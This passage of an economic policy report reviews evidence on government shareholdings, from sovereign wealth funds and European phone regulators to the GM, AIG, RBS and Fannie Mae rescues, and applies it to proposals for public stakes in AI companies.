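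The benefit also faded as Brazil's institutions developed. Once private investors trusted the courts and the stock market enough to fund companies, those companies had less need for long-term funding from the state.

Selection could still affect this result. The bank's staff may have been good at spotting companies that would have improved without its money, and comparing a company with its own past can't rule this out.

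Even if the Brazilian results are entirely right, little of the benefit would carry over to American AI companies. Anthropic has plenty of investors after its record share sale, and neither the Sanders bill nor OpenAI's offer would give the companies any new money. The absence of harm is more relevant, because Brazil's government also regulated the companies in which its bank bought shares, yet the purchases didn't make them less profitable on average. The finding about business groups points to a risk at xAI, where a public shareholder in xAI alone would depend on SpaceX to divide costs fairly between its rocket and chatbot businesses.

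### How investors react to sovereign wealth funds

*The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) uses share prices to gauge how shareholders react to state investors. It covers 1,018 purchases of shares in listed companies by 19 sovereign wealth funds between 1980 and 2012, and 5,975 purchases by private financial investors. For each purchase, it measures the abnormal return, which is the change in the company's share price around the announcement beyond what movements in the wider market would explain.

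Share prices rose by 0.84% on average when a sovereign wealth fund bought in, and by 4.82% when a private investor did. Most of this gap arises because sovereign funds prefer larger and more profitable companies, buy smaller stakes and seldom take control. After adjusting for these differences, Bortolotti and colleagues found a discount of 1.31% of the company's value. On OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, that would be about $11 billion, of which a 5% public shareholder would bear a little over $0.5 billion. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI has no listed shares and the discount measures how much less favorably investors react to a state buyer than to a private one.

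Bortolotti and colleagues considered two explanations for the discount. State funds might be too passive, leaving bad managers in their jobs, or they might interfere for political reasons. The results fit the second explanation better, because investors worried most about funds that bought large stakes and put directors on the board, which are the least passive. When a fund appointed a director, each additional percentage point of the company it bought lowered the reaction by about 0.1 percentage points. Larger purchases also went with worse reactions when politicians controlled the fund directly, as in Qatar and Abu Dhabi, but with better reactions when Norway's fund was the buyer. Norway's fund bought 0.34% of a company on average and took no board seats in any of its 402 purchases.

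A small stake can still come with political conditions. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi fund, announced in 2009 that it owned about 0.6% of General Electric and planned to buy more. The next year the two set up a joint finance company meant to help develop Abu Dhabi's financial sector and train its citizens. The rating agency Moody's later described this company's profitability as modest. Bortolotti and colleagues suspect that General Electric agreed to the venture in return for the investment.

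For purchases of less than 5%, they found that share prices fell by 0.55% when the buyer was a sovereign fund and rose by 0.60% when it was a private investor. For stakes of 5% or more, prices rose for both types of buyer, probably because a large purchase often comes before a takeover at a higher price. Nobody would expect the US Treasury to take over OpenAI after receiving 5% of it, so the reaction to small purchases may be the better guide.

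Bortolotti and colleagues tested whether investors were right to be wary by comparing the companies' later return on assets with that of similar companies in which private investors had bought similar stakes.

| Years after the purchase | Change with a sovereign fund | Change with a private investor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | −2.3 points | −0.6 points | −1.7 points |
| Two | −1.1 points | +5.9 points | −7.0 points |
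| Three | −1.8 points | +0.9 points | −2.6 points |

The seven-point difference after two years comes mostly from a jump among the privately backed companies, and most of that jump had disappeared a year later. The differences after one and three years are smaller and could plausibly be due to chance. In a further test, return on assets after three years was about 0.1 points lower for each percentage point of a company that a politically controlled fund had bought, or half a point lower for a 5% stake. The evidence for this is also weak, and Bortolotti and colleagues could match companies only on things they could observe, such as size and past profits. If sovereign funds tended to buy companies whose performance had just peaked, the matching would not account for it.

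Share-price reactions add to the evidence from profits because they reflect the favors investors expect from a government as well as the interference. If investors had expected a state shareholder to win the company gentler rules, they should have welcomed it more than a private one. But most of these purchases crossed borders, and a foreign government such as Norway's can't relax American regulations. A state's domestic purchases are therefore a fairer test. An earlier version of *Taming Leviathan* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Loss, 2019) reports that the discount was larger for domestic investments. Investors apparently expected a government that both owned and regulated a company to demand more from the company than it gave in return. This is some evidence against the Sanders–Schneier argument, although an average over many industries could hide a few in which the favors outweighed the demands.

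The discount was also larger for funds from undemocratic countries. These funds could reduce it by buying small stakes and not seeking control, while funds from democracies reduced it by taking an active role. On this evidence, investors might prefer an active American fund to a passive one. But they would care who directed the fund's involvement, and a commission whose members the president could dismiss might seem more like Abu Dhabi's arrangement than Norway's.

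### What lenders expect in a crisis

Lenders don't share in a company's profits, but they lose money if it fails, so the interest they demand reflects how likely they think a rescue is. Economists measure this with the credit spread, the extra interest a company pays on its bonds compared with a very safe borrower, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

Lenders may charge a company with a government shareholder less if they expect the government to save it. They may charge more if they think this expectation will lead managers to take bigger risks, or that politicians will drain the company's profits. *Government ownership and the cost of debt* (Borisova, Fotak and colleagues, 2015) examined bonds from 43 countries between 1991 and 2010. It found that government ownership generally made borrowing more expensive, but made it cheaper during financial crises and for companies that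 were more likely to be in trouble. Both effects appeared only when the shareholder was the company's own government, not a foreign one.

In a 2012 draft of the paper, which covered 1,279 bonds from 215 companies, companies with a government shareholder paid 52 basis points more to borrow in normal years and 24 basis points less in the crisis of 2008 to 2010. At those rates, an AI company with a government shareholder and $100 billion of debt would pay an extra $520 million a year in normal times and save $240 million a year in a crisis. Among companies with bonds below investment grade, which rating agencies consider more likely to default, those with a domestic government shareholder paid 133 basis points less during the crisis, which would save $1.33 billion a year on $100 billion of debt.

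Governments tend to buy into troubled companies, which pay high interest anyway. This could account for part of the 52 extra basis points in normal years, although Borisova and colleagues report that their results survive a correction for it. The same tendency would also have raised spreads in the crisis, yet lenders charged less, so the expectation of government support must have been fairly strong. However, some governments had also just put new money into these companies, which would have reassured lenders whether or not a further rescue was likely.

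During the crisis, each additional percentage point of government ownership was also associated with a spread about one basis point lower. At that rate, a 5% stake in the company with $100 billion of debt would save it around $50 million a year, and a 50% stake around $500 million. Lenders seem to treat government ownership as a guarantee that is weaker and less certain when the stake is small.

Lenders may be worse off when a government owns part of a company than when it owns all or none of it. Borisova and Megginson (2011), in *Does Government Ownership Affect the Cost of Debt?*, studied European companies that governments had sold wholly or in part. The spread on a company's debt rose by about three-quarters of a basis point for each percentage point the government sold, yet fully sold companies paid a lower spread than partly sold ones. Borisova and Megginson see this as a cost of slow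 privatization, because a partly sold company has lost some of the state's protection while its lenders still don't know what the state will want from it next. The Sanders bill would put AI companies in a similar position, though the government would be acquiring a stake rather than selling one. It would own half of each company and promise never to bail it out.

The effect of state ownership also depends on which part of the government holds the shares. In the 2012 draft, larger holdings by central governments lowered the cost of borrowing in the crisis, while large holdings by sovereign wealth funds and other state financial institutions raised it in normal years. Borisova and colleagues reason that lenders expect a rescue from a government with political reasons to prevent a failure, but are less likely to expect one from a fund that invests for a commercial return. Shares held directly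 by the Treasury would therefore be more likely to weaken an AI company's incentive to avoid losses than the same shares held by an independent fund.

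## Studies of how governments regulate firms they own

Share prices and interest rates show how investors expect a government to treat a company it partly owns. A few researchers have studied that treatment directly by comparing how state-owned and private companies fared under the same rules. The closest test of the Sanders–Schneier argument comes from European telephone companies around 2000, when governments still owned shares in many of the old national monopolies and were also responsible for regulating what those companies charged their new competitors.

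### What competitors paid to connect

When a customer of a new phone company calls a customer of the old monopoly, the new company must pay the old one an interconnection fee to deliver the call. The economist Martin Cave remarked that a change of a few percent in this fee could decide whether a new company made a profit, because at first half of its revenue might go to the old one. European Union law required the fees to reflect costs, but experts disagreed about how to calculate those costs, so a regulator could favor the old company without openly breaking the rule.

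*The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (Edwards and Waverman, 2006) uses the fees for 1997 to 2003 from the 15 countries that then belonged to the EU, a total of 101 yearly observations. On average, the state owned 41% of the old monopoly. The paper also scores each regulator's independence from its government on 12 points, such as whether its members served fixed terms, parliament helped to appoint them, it had enough staff, and it shared its powers with a ministry. The average score was about 6.5.

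The table covers every country in which the state owned either all or none of the old monopoly in 1998.

| Country | State's share | Regulator's independence (out of 12) | Fee per minute, in eurocents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 100% | 4.5 | 2.23 |
| Austria | 100% | 1.5 | 1.82 |
| Finland | 100% | 5.5 | 1.80 |
| Sweden | 100% | 7.75 | 1.09 |
| Spain | 0% | 6.75 | 1.50 |
| Denmark | 0% | 5.75 | 0.98 |
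| United Kingdom | 0% | 5.75 | 0.58 |

The fee averaged about 1.7 cents where the state owned the whole company and 1.0 cent where it had no stake. Among the wholly state-owned companies, the one with the most independent regulator charged the least. But Portugal had the highest fee in the EU, 3.23 cents, even though the state owned only 25% of the company and the regulator scored 7.75 for independence.

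Edwards and Waverman then adjusted for the year and for how much of the population lived in towns, where networks are cheaper to run. If *s* is the state's share and *I* is the regulator's independence score, their preferred estimate of the extra fee that goes with state ownership is

*s* × (2.618 − 0.344*I*)

Under a regulator of average independence, a wholly state-owned company received about 0.38 cents a minute more than a private one, which is more than a third of the average fee of 1.07 cents. Each further point of independence reduced this advantage by 0.34 cents, so one more safeguard would have removed most of it. The formula shouldn't be taken too literally, though, because at a score of 9 it gives a state-owned company almost half a cent less than a private one, which is hard to believe.

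Where the state had sold all its shares, the regulator's independence made no measurable difference to the fee. This is the study's most persuasive finding, because if independent regulators had simply been better at calculating costs, fees should have been lower for private companies too. Independence seems to have mattered because it kept the state, as owner, out of the decision.

Edwards and Waverman mostly compared countries with each other, because ownership changed too slowly for them to learn much from changes within each one. A government that kept its phone company might also have been friendlier to it for other reasons, such as a strong trade union. The independence score covers only formal rules, and Britain scored below average although most experts considered its regulator the best example in Europe. An earlier study by Johannes Bauer also found higher fees where the state owned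 more, but no benefit from independence. Bauer had only 15 observations, all from one year.

Governments that planned to sell their shares had a particular reason to keep the fees high, since buyers would pay more for a company with weak competitors. Michael Beesley, who advised the British government on opening up its markets in the 1980s, is supposed to have said that "privatization is the enemy of liberalization". A government that wanted a good price for its AI shares would have the same incentive to keep competitors weak.

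### Violations and penalties in the United States

The European governments could gain money from a regulator's favors. American cities that run their own power plants or waterworks usually can't gain this way from a federal or state environmental agency, yet they too seem to get gentler treatment. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro 2016) compares public and private owners under two federal laws. It uses Clean Air Act records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants (11% public) and 1,009 hospitals (18% public), and Safe Drinking Water Act records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities (89% public).

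The comparisons in the table adjust for factors such as facility size and poverty in the surrounding county. The penalty figures are for facilities that had already broken the rules.

| Outcome | Public owners compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of the air rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious breach of the air rules | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Breaches of water health standards | 14% more | Yes |
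| Breaches of water testing and reporting rules | 29% more | Yes |
| Any penalty under the air rules | 1% less likely | No |
| Fine under the air rules | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action under the water rules | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The evidence on violations is stronger than the evidence on leniency, where only the difference in fines is clearly more than chance. Only about 5% of the power plants and hospitals committed a serious breach of the air rules in a typical year, and public ownership raised that share by about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other type of large air polluter, the difference between public and private owners was no longer significant, which they attributed to the wide variety of facilities in the larger group.

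Their explanation is that public bodies find it harder to pay for compliance and have less to lose by breaking the rules. A private company that needs a new filter can usually pass the cost on to its customers, especially if its competitors have to buy one too. The manager of a city waterworks has to persuade politicians to raise water charges, which voters dislike. A public body that breaks the rules has no shareholders to sell their shares and seldom has competitors to take its customers. If a regulator does act, a public body often has allies who can overturn the decision. For example, after the Tennessee Valley Authority lost a series of court cases over the environmental damage from its Tellico Dam, Congress exempted the dam from the law.

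Penalizing a government-owned firm also makes less sense for the regulator. If it fines a city waterworks, the people it is trying to protect end up paying. An environmental agency also cannot close the only waterworks in town or, in Konisky and Teodoro's example, put the US Navy out of business. James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal concluded from such cases in 1977 that large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation "may be incompatible".

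Of the 346 public power plants, 302 belonged to local governments and only 15 to the federal government. Federal and state agencies enforced the law, and they had no financial interest in the plants. The study therefore supports the claim that regulators go easy on public bodies, but it doesn't show that they do so to protect the government's income.

A government also has less reason to be lenient as the public's share of a company falls. When the public owns the whole company, it pays any fine to itself, but if it owned 5% of OpenAI, private investors would bear 95% of the fine.

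### State-owned companies with better environmental records

Large listed companies look quite different. Hsu, Liang and Matos (2021), in *Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement*, studied 3,902 of them in 44 countries from 2004 to 2017. They counted a company as state-owned if a government controlled at least 25% of the votes, which was true of about 8% of the sample. They measured environmental performance with ratings from 0 to 100 that compare each company with others in its industry worldwide.

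State-owned companies averaged 59.3 and the others 53.0. The gap shrank to 3.3 points after Hsu and colleagues adjusted for country, industry, size, profitability and other differences. The state-owned companies also emitted less carbon dioxide for their size, although fewer than half of the yearly records included emissions. They scored higher with two other rating agencies as well, by about 6 and 2 points out of 100.

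A company's ownership rarely changed during those years, so Hsu and colleagues looked for moments when governments suddenly had more reason to care about the environment. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, state-owned companies raised their scores by about 3.3 points more than private companies did. The response was strongest among utilities in countries with many nuclear reactors. Scores also rose faster at state-owned companies after a country's government moved left, though the evidence for this is weaker. Both results suggest the companies were responding to what their owners wanted.

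Managers may have contributed more than governments to some of the improvement. State-owned companies scored particularly well when their chief executive was at least 60 or had held the job for a long time, and less well when they had good corporate governance. Hsu and colleagues suspect that some executives spent company money on environmental projects to improve their own reputation or prepare for a political career.

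These findings may be compatible with the American ones, because the ratings reward policies, research and green products, while Konisky and Teodoro counted breaches of particular rules. A state-owned power company might build wind farms because ministers want them but file its emissions reports late because nobody will fine it. It would then score well in the ratings despite having many breaches in Konisky and Teodoro's count.

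The owners also had different amounts of money to spend. A listed company can pay for cleaner equipment out of its profits, so private shareholders bear part of the cost, but a city waterworks has no such shareholders. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, politicians like it best when private shareholders bear part of the cost.

The strength of the law may matter most. Hsu and colleagues found the advantage of state-owned companies mainly in countries with weak environmental regulation, where a government could use ownership to achieve what it hadn't required by law. The United States has detailed rules on air and water, so an American public owner has less to add and more to gain from lenient enforcement. This would explain both results, though neither study tests it directly.

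Research on China also suggests that the effect depends on local government. Liang and Langbein (2021) found that provinces where state-owned companies were more dominant emitted less sulfur dioxide, but only if they had few corruption investigations. That condition is hard to interpret, since few investigations could mean either that officials are honest or that nobody is checking.

### Separating the owner from the regulator

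The usual remedy for the owner-regulator conflict is to give the two jobs to different officials. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, has published guidelines on this since 2005. The latest version, *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024), calls for a clear separation between the officials who manage the state's shares and those who regulate the market or make policy for it. Ideally, a single body would hold all the state's shares. The guidelines also recommend that politicians who can affect a company's business conditions not sit on its board, and that state-owned companies obey the same laws as their competitors.

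Under the guidelines, state-owned companies should earn returns comparable to those of private competitors, except where they provide a public service at the state's request. The aim is to let one group of officials pursue a good return while another regulates as if the state owned no companies.

Edwards and Waverman provide some evidence that this can work, but also that formal separation isn't enough. EU law already required any country that kept control of its phone company to separate that control from regulation, but state-owned companies still received higher fees where the regulator had few protections from its own government. The study can't show which protection is most useful, because the 12 points counted equally and the results held when any one was left out.

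The Philippines has a similar problem in antitrust. A 2011 law requires a clear separation of roles, and the competition authority can investigate state-owned companies. But BusinessWorld reports that the OECD found the authority had never taken action against one. Perhaps none had broken the law, but the OECD also found that public purchasing tended to favor them.

The guidelines are not binding, and the OECD admits that countries vary a good deal in how closely they follow them. The guidelines also cover only companies that the state controls, so OpenAI's proposed 5% stake would normally fall outside them. The Sanders bill is a borderline case. It would give the government half of the votes, just short of a majority, so whether the guidelines applied would depend on how much influence the government gained from its board seats.

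The bill follows the OECD's advice by creating a separate commission, but goes against it by giving the commission social goals. The OECD warns that combining ownership with policy leads to confusion about goals. More importantly, the European fees were lower where the regulator was independent. Even if the commission protected the shares from political interference, it would not protect the officials who write AI rules.

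Those officials have little protection. The Trump administration was discussing a stake in OpenAI in the same month it got the company to delay a model. If Baker is right that the president can now choose who runs almost every federal agency, Congress couldn't easily create the kind of regulator that worked best in Europe.

### From phone companies to AI developers

The European estimate roughly implies that, with an average regulator, a 5% stake would be associated with a fee about 2% above the average, and a 50% stake with one about 18% above it. This assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the state's share, and very few of the governments in the study owned as little as 5%. The study also can't show whether officials respond to the percentage the state owns or to the amount of money involved, and a finance minister might take 5% of OpenAI more seriously than a large share of Luxembourg's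 phone company.

An interconnection fee is also simpler than a safety rule. The regulator sets a price, and each extra cent goes directly from one company to another. A rule about testing AI models affects profits less predictably, and the people it protects may be neither customers nor competitors. But AI regulators would have at least as much discretion as the officials who calculated the cost of a phone call, so bias would be no easier to detect.

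The European governments regulated in a way that made it harder for new companies to compete with their phone companies, though they didn't regulate their phone companies any less. The same could happen in AI through rules that look strict. Suppose every developer of a powerful model has to pay $50 million for a license. OpenAI could easily pay, but a small rival might have to give up. Under the Sanders bill, the government would own half of each established company and no part of those too small for the tax, so it would have a financial reason to favor the license even if the license did little for safety.

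Less of the American evidence applies to AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic don't need a city council's permission to raise their prices, and if the government owned 5% of them, private investors would bear most of any fine. But the companies might get the kind of political support that saved the Tellico Dam. Members of Congress who had promised voters a yearly payment from AI shares could be sympathetic when one of the companies asked for an exemption.

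Hsu and colleagues' results offer some hope that a government would use its shares to make AI companies more careful, particularly if the law remained weak. But the improvement they found was small, and it came from stakes that governments held directly in domestic companies. They found no such effect for sovereign wealth funds, which they think invest mainly for financial returns. The fund OpenAI proposed would pay a dividend, so it would resemble those funds more than the governments whose companies scored well.

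## Rescue stakes in General Motors, AIG, RBS, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Europe's governments had owned their phone companies for decades. In 2008 and 2009 the American and British governments became the main owners of several large private companies within months, because the companies were close to failure and officials feared the damage their collapse would do. Both governments kept regulating and taxing the companies they owned.

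### General Motors

General Motors was running out of cash when George W. Bush's administration lent it $13.4 billion in December 2008. The company filed for bankruptcy in June 2009, and in July a new company took over the factories and brands worth keeping. The Treasury got 61% of the new company's ordinary shares in return for most of its loans, according to GoAuto's *US government sells last GM shares* (2013). It also got some preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders are paid.

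The Obama administration published its rules for such stakes on the day of the bankruptcy filing. The government would set any conditions before it invested. Afterward it would leave daily management alone, vote only on major matters such as the election of directors, and sell as soon as it reasonably could.

The most famous exception came in March 2009, before the Treasury owned any GM shares, when the administration's auto team made chief executive Rick Wagoner resign as a condition of further loans. Lenders to a nearly bankrupt company often have this kind of power, so the episode is weak evidence about shareholders. The Treasury then chose Edward Whitacre to chair the new company, and in December 2009 the board replaced Wagoner's successor. Officials called this the board's own decision, though the Treasury had picked most of its members.

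The government pressed GM first to close dealerships faster and then to reinstate some of them. GM had planned to drop about 300 a year, but it sped up the closures after the Treasury's auto team rejected its first restructuring plan in March 2009. The inspector general for TARP, the rescue program that paid for most of the stake, later criticized the team for giving too little thought to the jobs at risk. In December 2009, when the Treasury was already the majority owner, Congress passed a law that let dropped dealers take GM to arbitration, and within three months GM had offered to reinstate 661 of them. Barney Frank, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, had also persuaded GM in June 2009 to postpone closing a parts warehouse in Massachusetts.

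Pay was a formal exception to the hands-off policy. Congress had restricted pay at companies that took rescue money, and a Treasury official called the special master had to approve GM's top executives' pay. The limits loosened over time. In 2013 the inspector general complained that the Treasury had approved every raise that GM, AIG and the lender Ally requested for their top executives in 2012.

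The U.S. Department of the Treasury was in a hurry to sell its GM shares. By the end of 2010 it had recovered $23.1 billion of the $49.5 billion it put into the company and still held about 500 million shares. It needed almost $53 a share to recover the rest, and GM had just sold shares to the public at $33. The Treasury sold anyway, for about $32 a share on average, and finished in December 2013. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sells rest of GM stock* (2013) reported a recovery of $39 billion and a loss of $10.5 billion, and said officials had never expected to get everything back. GM's shares didn't reach $53 until 2021, so waiting to break even would have been expensive too. The GM sale fits two norms of American government ownership that Templin lists in the *Administrative Law Review*, a preference for short holding periods and the idea that the government needn't maximize its return.

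### Whether the safety regulator spared GM

In February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last GM shares, GM began to recall 2.6 million cars. A weak ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had missed the defect for years, yet in 2010 it had fined Toyota for reporting defects late. Some people suspected the agency had protected a company the government owned and penalized a foreign competitor.

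| Date | Event | Did the Treasury own GM shares? |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | A GM engineer approves a switch that doesn't meet the company's own specification | No |
| 2007 | An NHTSA official proposes an investigation into airbag failures, and the agency declines | No |
| 2010 | NHTSA reviews the airbag failures again and finds no trend | Yes |
| 2010 | NHTSA fines Toyota a total of $48.8 million | Yes |
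| February 2014 | GM begins the recall | No |
| May 2014 | NHTSA fines GM $35 million, the legal maximum | No |

Ownership can't explain the first refusal, which came well over a year before the government had any shares. It could explain the second, but no evidence has emerged that anyone at the agency was thinking of the Treasury's investment. The agency had also been lenient with Toyota. Since 2003 it had looked several times into complaints about Toyotas that sped up on their own, and it had closed most of those inquiries without a recall. It became much tougher after a crash near San Diego killed four people in August 2009 and made national news.

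GM also hid the defect from the regulator. In a 2015 settlement with prosecutors, it admitted failing to disclose the defect from the spring of 2012 until February 2014. The Transportation Department's inspector general blamed the regulator's wider failures on weak data and poorly trained staff. Incompetence and concealment explain the ignition case well enough without favoritism, but they don't rule out favoritism in the 2010 review.

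The Chevrolet Volt, GM's electric car, provides a somewhat better test because the episode happened entirely while the Treasury owned about a third of the company. In June 2011 a Volt caught fire three weeks after a crash test by the federal auto safety agency. The public learned of the fire in November, shortly before the agency opened a formal investigation. House Republicans accused officials of protecting GM, and the agency replied that its engineers had needed the time to find the cause. It closed the case in January 2012 without a recall, after GM agreed to strengthen the car. The delay is suspicious, but President Obama had promoted electric cars as national policy and would have had a reason to protect the Volt even if the government had owned none of GM.

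The Treasury was one of GM's largest shareholders for most of the time that the company was hiding its faulty switch, and apparently didn't know about the defect. An owner that stays out of daily management doesn't normally hear about a faulty part, so a public shareholder in OpenAI under the same rules wouldn't normally hear about a failed safety test.

### AIG and the tax exemption

The insurer AIG had promised to cover other financial companies' losses on mortgage securities, and in September 2008 it couldn't pay. The Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion and demanded almost 80% of the company in return. The government also replaced the chief executive. The Fed put the voting shares into a trust with three independent trustees so that a bank supervisor would not be directing an insurer.

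The government's main goal at first was to prevent a wider collapse. In November 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged for banks to receive the full value of about $62 billion of contracts with AIG. It had asked the banks for a discount, and nearly all refused. An owner that cared only about AIG's value would probably have bargained harder, but the New York Fed was also trying to keep the banks from failing.

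Politicians cared more about bonuses. In March 2009, AIG paid about $165 million in bonuses to employees of the unit that had sold the contracts. In response, the House of Representatives voted to tax such bonuses at 90%, but the Senate never passed the bill.

AIG sold large foreign insurance businesses to repay its loans, and in January 2011 the government exchanged its remaining claims for ordinary shares. That left the Treasury with 92% of AIG. It sold the whole stake in six offerings over 19 months, according to the Washington Examiner's *Treasury sells remaining shares of AIG*. By the last sale, in December 2012, the Treasury and the Fed had recovered the $182.3 billion they had committed, plus a gain of $22.7 billion, the U.S. Treasury announced in *Treasury Receives Payment From Its Final Sale of AIG Common Stock*. The Fed made $17.7 billion of that gain and the Treasury $5 billion,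 partly on shares that the Fed had demanded as a condition of its loans.

The Treasury also helped AIG and GM in a way no private shareholder could, by using its power to make tax rules. When more than half of a company's ownership changes hands, the law sharply limits the company's use of past losses to reduce its taxes. The limit is meant to stop investors from buying failed companies for their tax losses. The Treasury ruled that its own rescue stakes did not trigger the limit. News reports put the possible benefit to GM at up to $45 billion, and AIG recorded a tax gain of $17.7 billion at the end of 2011.

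The exemption made no sense as a pure investment. If it saved GM $1 billion, the Treasury lost $1 billion of tax, while its 61% stake gained at most $610 million and the other shareholders got the rest. But a higher share price made the rescue look cheaper when the Treasury sold, and nobody would add up the lost tax for years. Officials could fairly answer that they weren't trafficking in tax losses, but this is still the clearest case in the American rescues of an owner relaxing a general rule for its own companies. The same issue could arise with OpenAI, which has tens of billions of dollars of past losses. A levy of half its shares would bring it right up to the same limit, and selling new shares to other investors could push it past that limit.

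### RBS

The British government put £45.5 billion into the Royal Bank of Scotland in 2008 and 2009, and its stake peaked at 84.4%, according to the UK government's *Government completes exit from NatWest*. Some of the stake was in B shares, which generally carried no vote.

To distance ministers from RBS, the Treasury set up a company, UK Financial Investments, to hold the shares. It was supposed to manage them commercially, protect their value and eventually sell them. UK Government Investments (UKGI) replaced it in 2018. The arrangement was a form of arm's-length ownership, as in Norway and Singapore, but the Treasury owned the holding company and ministers still made the big decisions.

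The holding company's voting was usually uneventful. At the bank's annual meeting in April 2025, UKGI voted for 26 of the 27 resolutions (UKGI, 2025). It didn't vote on the other, which would let the bank buy back shares directly from the Treasury, because the state would have been on both sides of the deal.

Ministers got most of what they wanted without relying on the government's shareholding. In 2009 the government agreed to insure RBS against losses on its worst loans, and in return the bank promised to lend an extra £25 billion within a year. The government could have demanded that promise as a condition of the insurance without owning any shares. RBS met the mortgage part of the target, but its lending to businesses shrank. A bank repairing its finances has good reasons to refuse risky loans, so the pressure to lend conflicted with the aim of protecting the shares' value.

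Politicians mostly relied on embarrassment to restrain bonuses at RBS. Stephen Hester, the chief executive hired to rescue the bank, gave up a bonus of almost £1 million in January 2012 when Parliament was about to debate it. In 2014 RBS wanted to pay some bankers bonuses worth twice their salary, which European law allowed if shareholders agreed. UK Financial Investments, the arm's-length body that managed the state's shares, told the bank it would vote no, and RBS dropped the idea. UK Financial Investments had used the state's votes for a political purpose, though a commercial shareholder might also have objected to bigger bonuses at a bank that was still making losses.

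The bank's chief executives needed ministers' approval whatever the rules were. Hester left in 2013, and many people attributed his departure to the Treasury. Ten years later, when the state owned about 39% of the bank, Alison Rose admitted to being the source of an inaccurate news report about why it was closing the politician Nigel Farage's account. The board announced that it still had confidence in her, but senior ministers made it known that they did not, and she resigned within hours.

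British regulators did not obviously spare RBS. In February 2013 the Financial Services Authority fined it £87.5 million for rigging Libor, an interest rate used in contracts around the world. The regulator had already fined Barclays, in which the state had no stake, £59.5 million and the Swiss bank UBS £160 million for similar conduct. The offenses differed in seriousness, so the fines can't prove that the regulator was neutral. The British public bore most of the cost of RBS's fine as its owner, which is one reason the chancellor, George Osborne, insisted that the bank recover its American penalties from bankers' pay.

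The government sold its final shares on 30 May 2025, almost 17 years after the rescue. It had received £35 billion, about £10.5 billion less than it put in. Share sales brought in £24.8 billion, dividends £4.9 billion, and fees and other payments for its support £5.3 billion. The first sale, in 2015, was the most controversial because the government accepted 330 pence each for shares that had cost it about 502 pence each.

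The government gave more weight to price in later sales. UKGI's *NatWest Group* reports that from 2021 a broker sold shares gradually on the open market, and only at prices that represented value for money for taxpayers. In 2024 a new government cancelled a planned offer to the general public, even though a wide public sale might have won votes, because the discount needed to attract small investors could have cost hundreds of millions of pounds.

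### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders, bundle them into bonds and guarantee payment to investors. Both were private companies with a public purpose when the housing market collapsed. In September 2008 their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), put them into conservatorship, which gave the agency the powers of their boards and shareholders. The government has therefore combined the jobs of owner and regulator more completely here than in any of the other rescues.

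The Treasury promised to cover the companies' losses. In return, each company gave it senior preferred stock and a warrant. The stock carried a 10% yearly dividend and a liquidation preference, the sum that the Treasury must receive before any other shareholder gets anything. The warrant gave the Treasury the right to buy 79.9% of the company's ordinary shares for almost nothing. The Treasury has never used the warrants.

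For several years Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac couldn't earn enough to cover the 10% dividend they owed the Treasury, so they borrowed from the Treasury to pay it. In August 2012 the two sides replaced the fixed dividend with what Mondaq describes as a quarterly sweep of every dollar of profit. The companies could keep only a small reserve, due to shrink to nothing by 2018. The Treasury said it wanted taxpayers to benefit from all the earnings and the companies to wind down faster (announcement reproduced in Wei (2012), *The US Treasury Takes Steps to Expedite Wind Down*). The FHFA's acting director, Edward DeMarco, defended the change as important for the stability of housing finance (FHFA (2012)).

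After the housing market recovered, Fannie Mae paid the Treasury $59.4 billion in June 2013. Under the old terms it would have owed a little under $12 billion for the whole year. Freddie Mac has drawn $71.6 billion from the Treasury and paid $119.7 billion in dividends (Freddie Mac, 2026). Fannie Mae has drawn $119.8 billion and paid about $181 billion. Together they have paid around $110 billion more than they received, but none of the dividends counted as repayment.

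The sweep also kept the companies under government control. A financial company needs capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before creditors lose anything, and a company that gives up all its profit can't build any. No regulator would let a private mortgage company of this size operate with almost no capital. The FHFA allowed it because the Treasury backed the companies. This comes very close to what Sanders and Schneier predict, because the regulator set aside the main safety rule for a financial company while the government, as owner, received the profits that would otherwise have become capital.

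Later agreements, from 2019 and 2021, let Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac keep their profits, but the Treasury's claim on the companies, called its liquidation preference, grows as they do so. U.S. Treasury (2026) reports that the Treasury received no cash dividends in the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, and that its liquidation preference rose in 2025 by $15.2 billion at Fannie Mae and $11.6 billion at Freddie Mac. By June 2026 the two preferences totaled about $381 billion.

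Fannie Mae's *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows that an exit is far away. In June 2026 the company was $208 billion short of its full capital requirement. The gap had narrowed by $7 billion in six months, and at that pace it would take about 15 years to close. More than half of it exists because the Treasury's $120.8 billion of senior preferred stock doesn't count as capital, so the government could shorten that time by giving up or converting the stock.

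Congress has also used Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to raise money. In 2011 it made them charge an extra 0.1% a year for guaranteeing loans, or about $300 a year on a $300,000 mortgage, to help pay for a temporary cut in payroll taxes. It later extended the charge in an infrastructure law. Fannie Mae collected $1.7 billion for the Treasury this way in the first half of 2026. It's easier for a government to tax mortgages through two companies it controls, though it could do so without owning any company.

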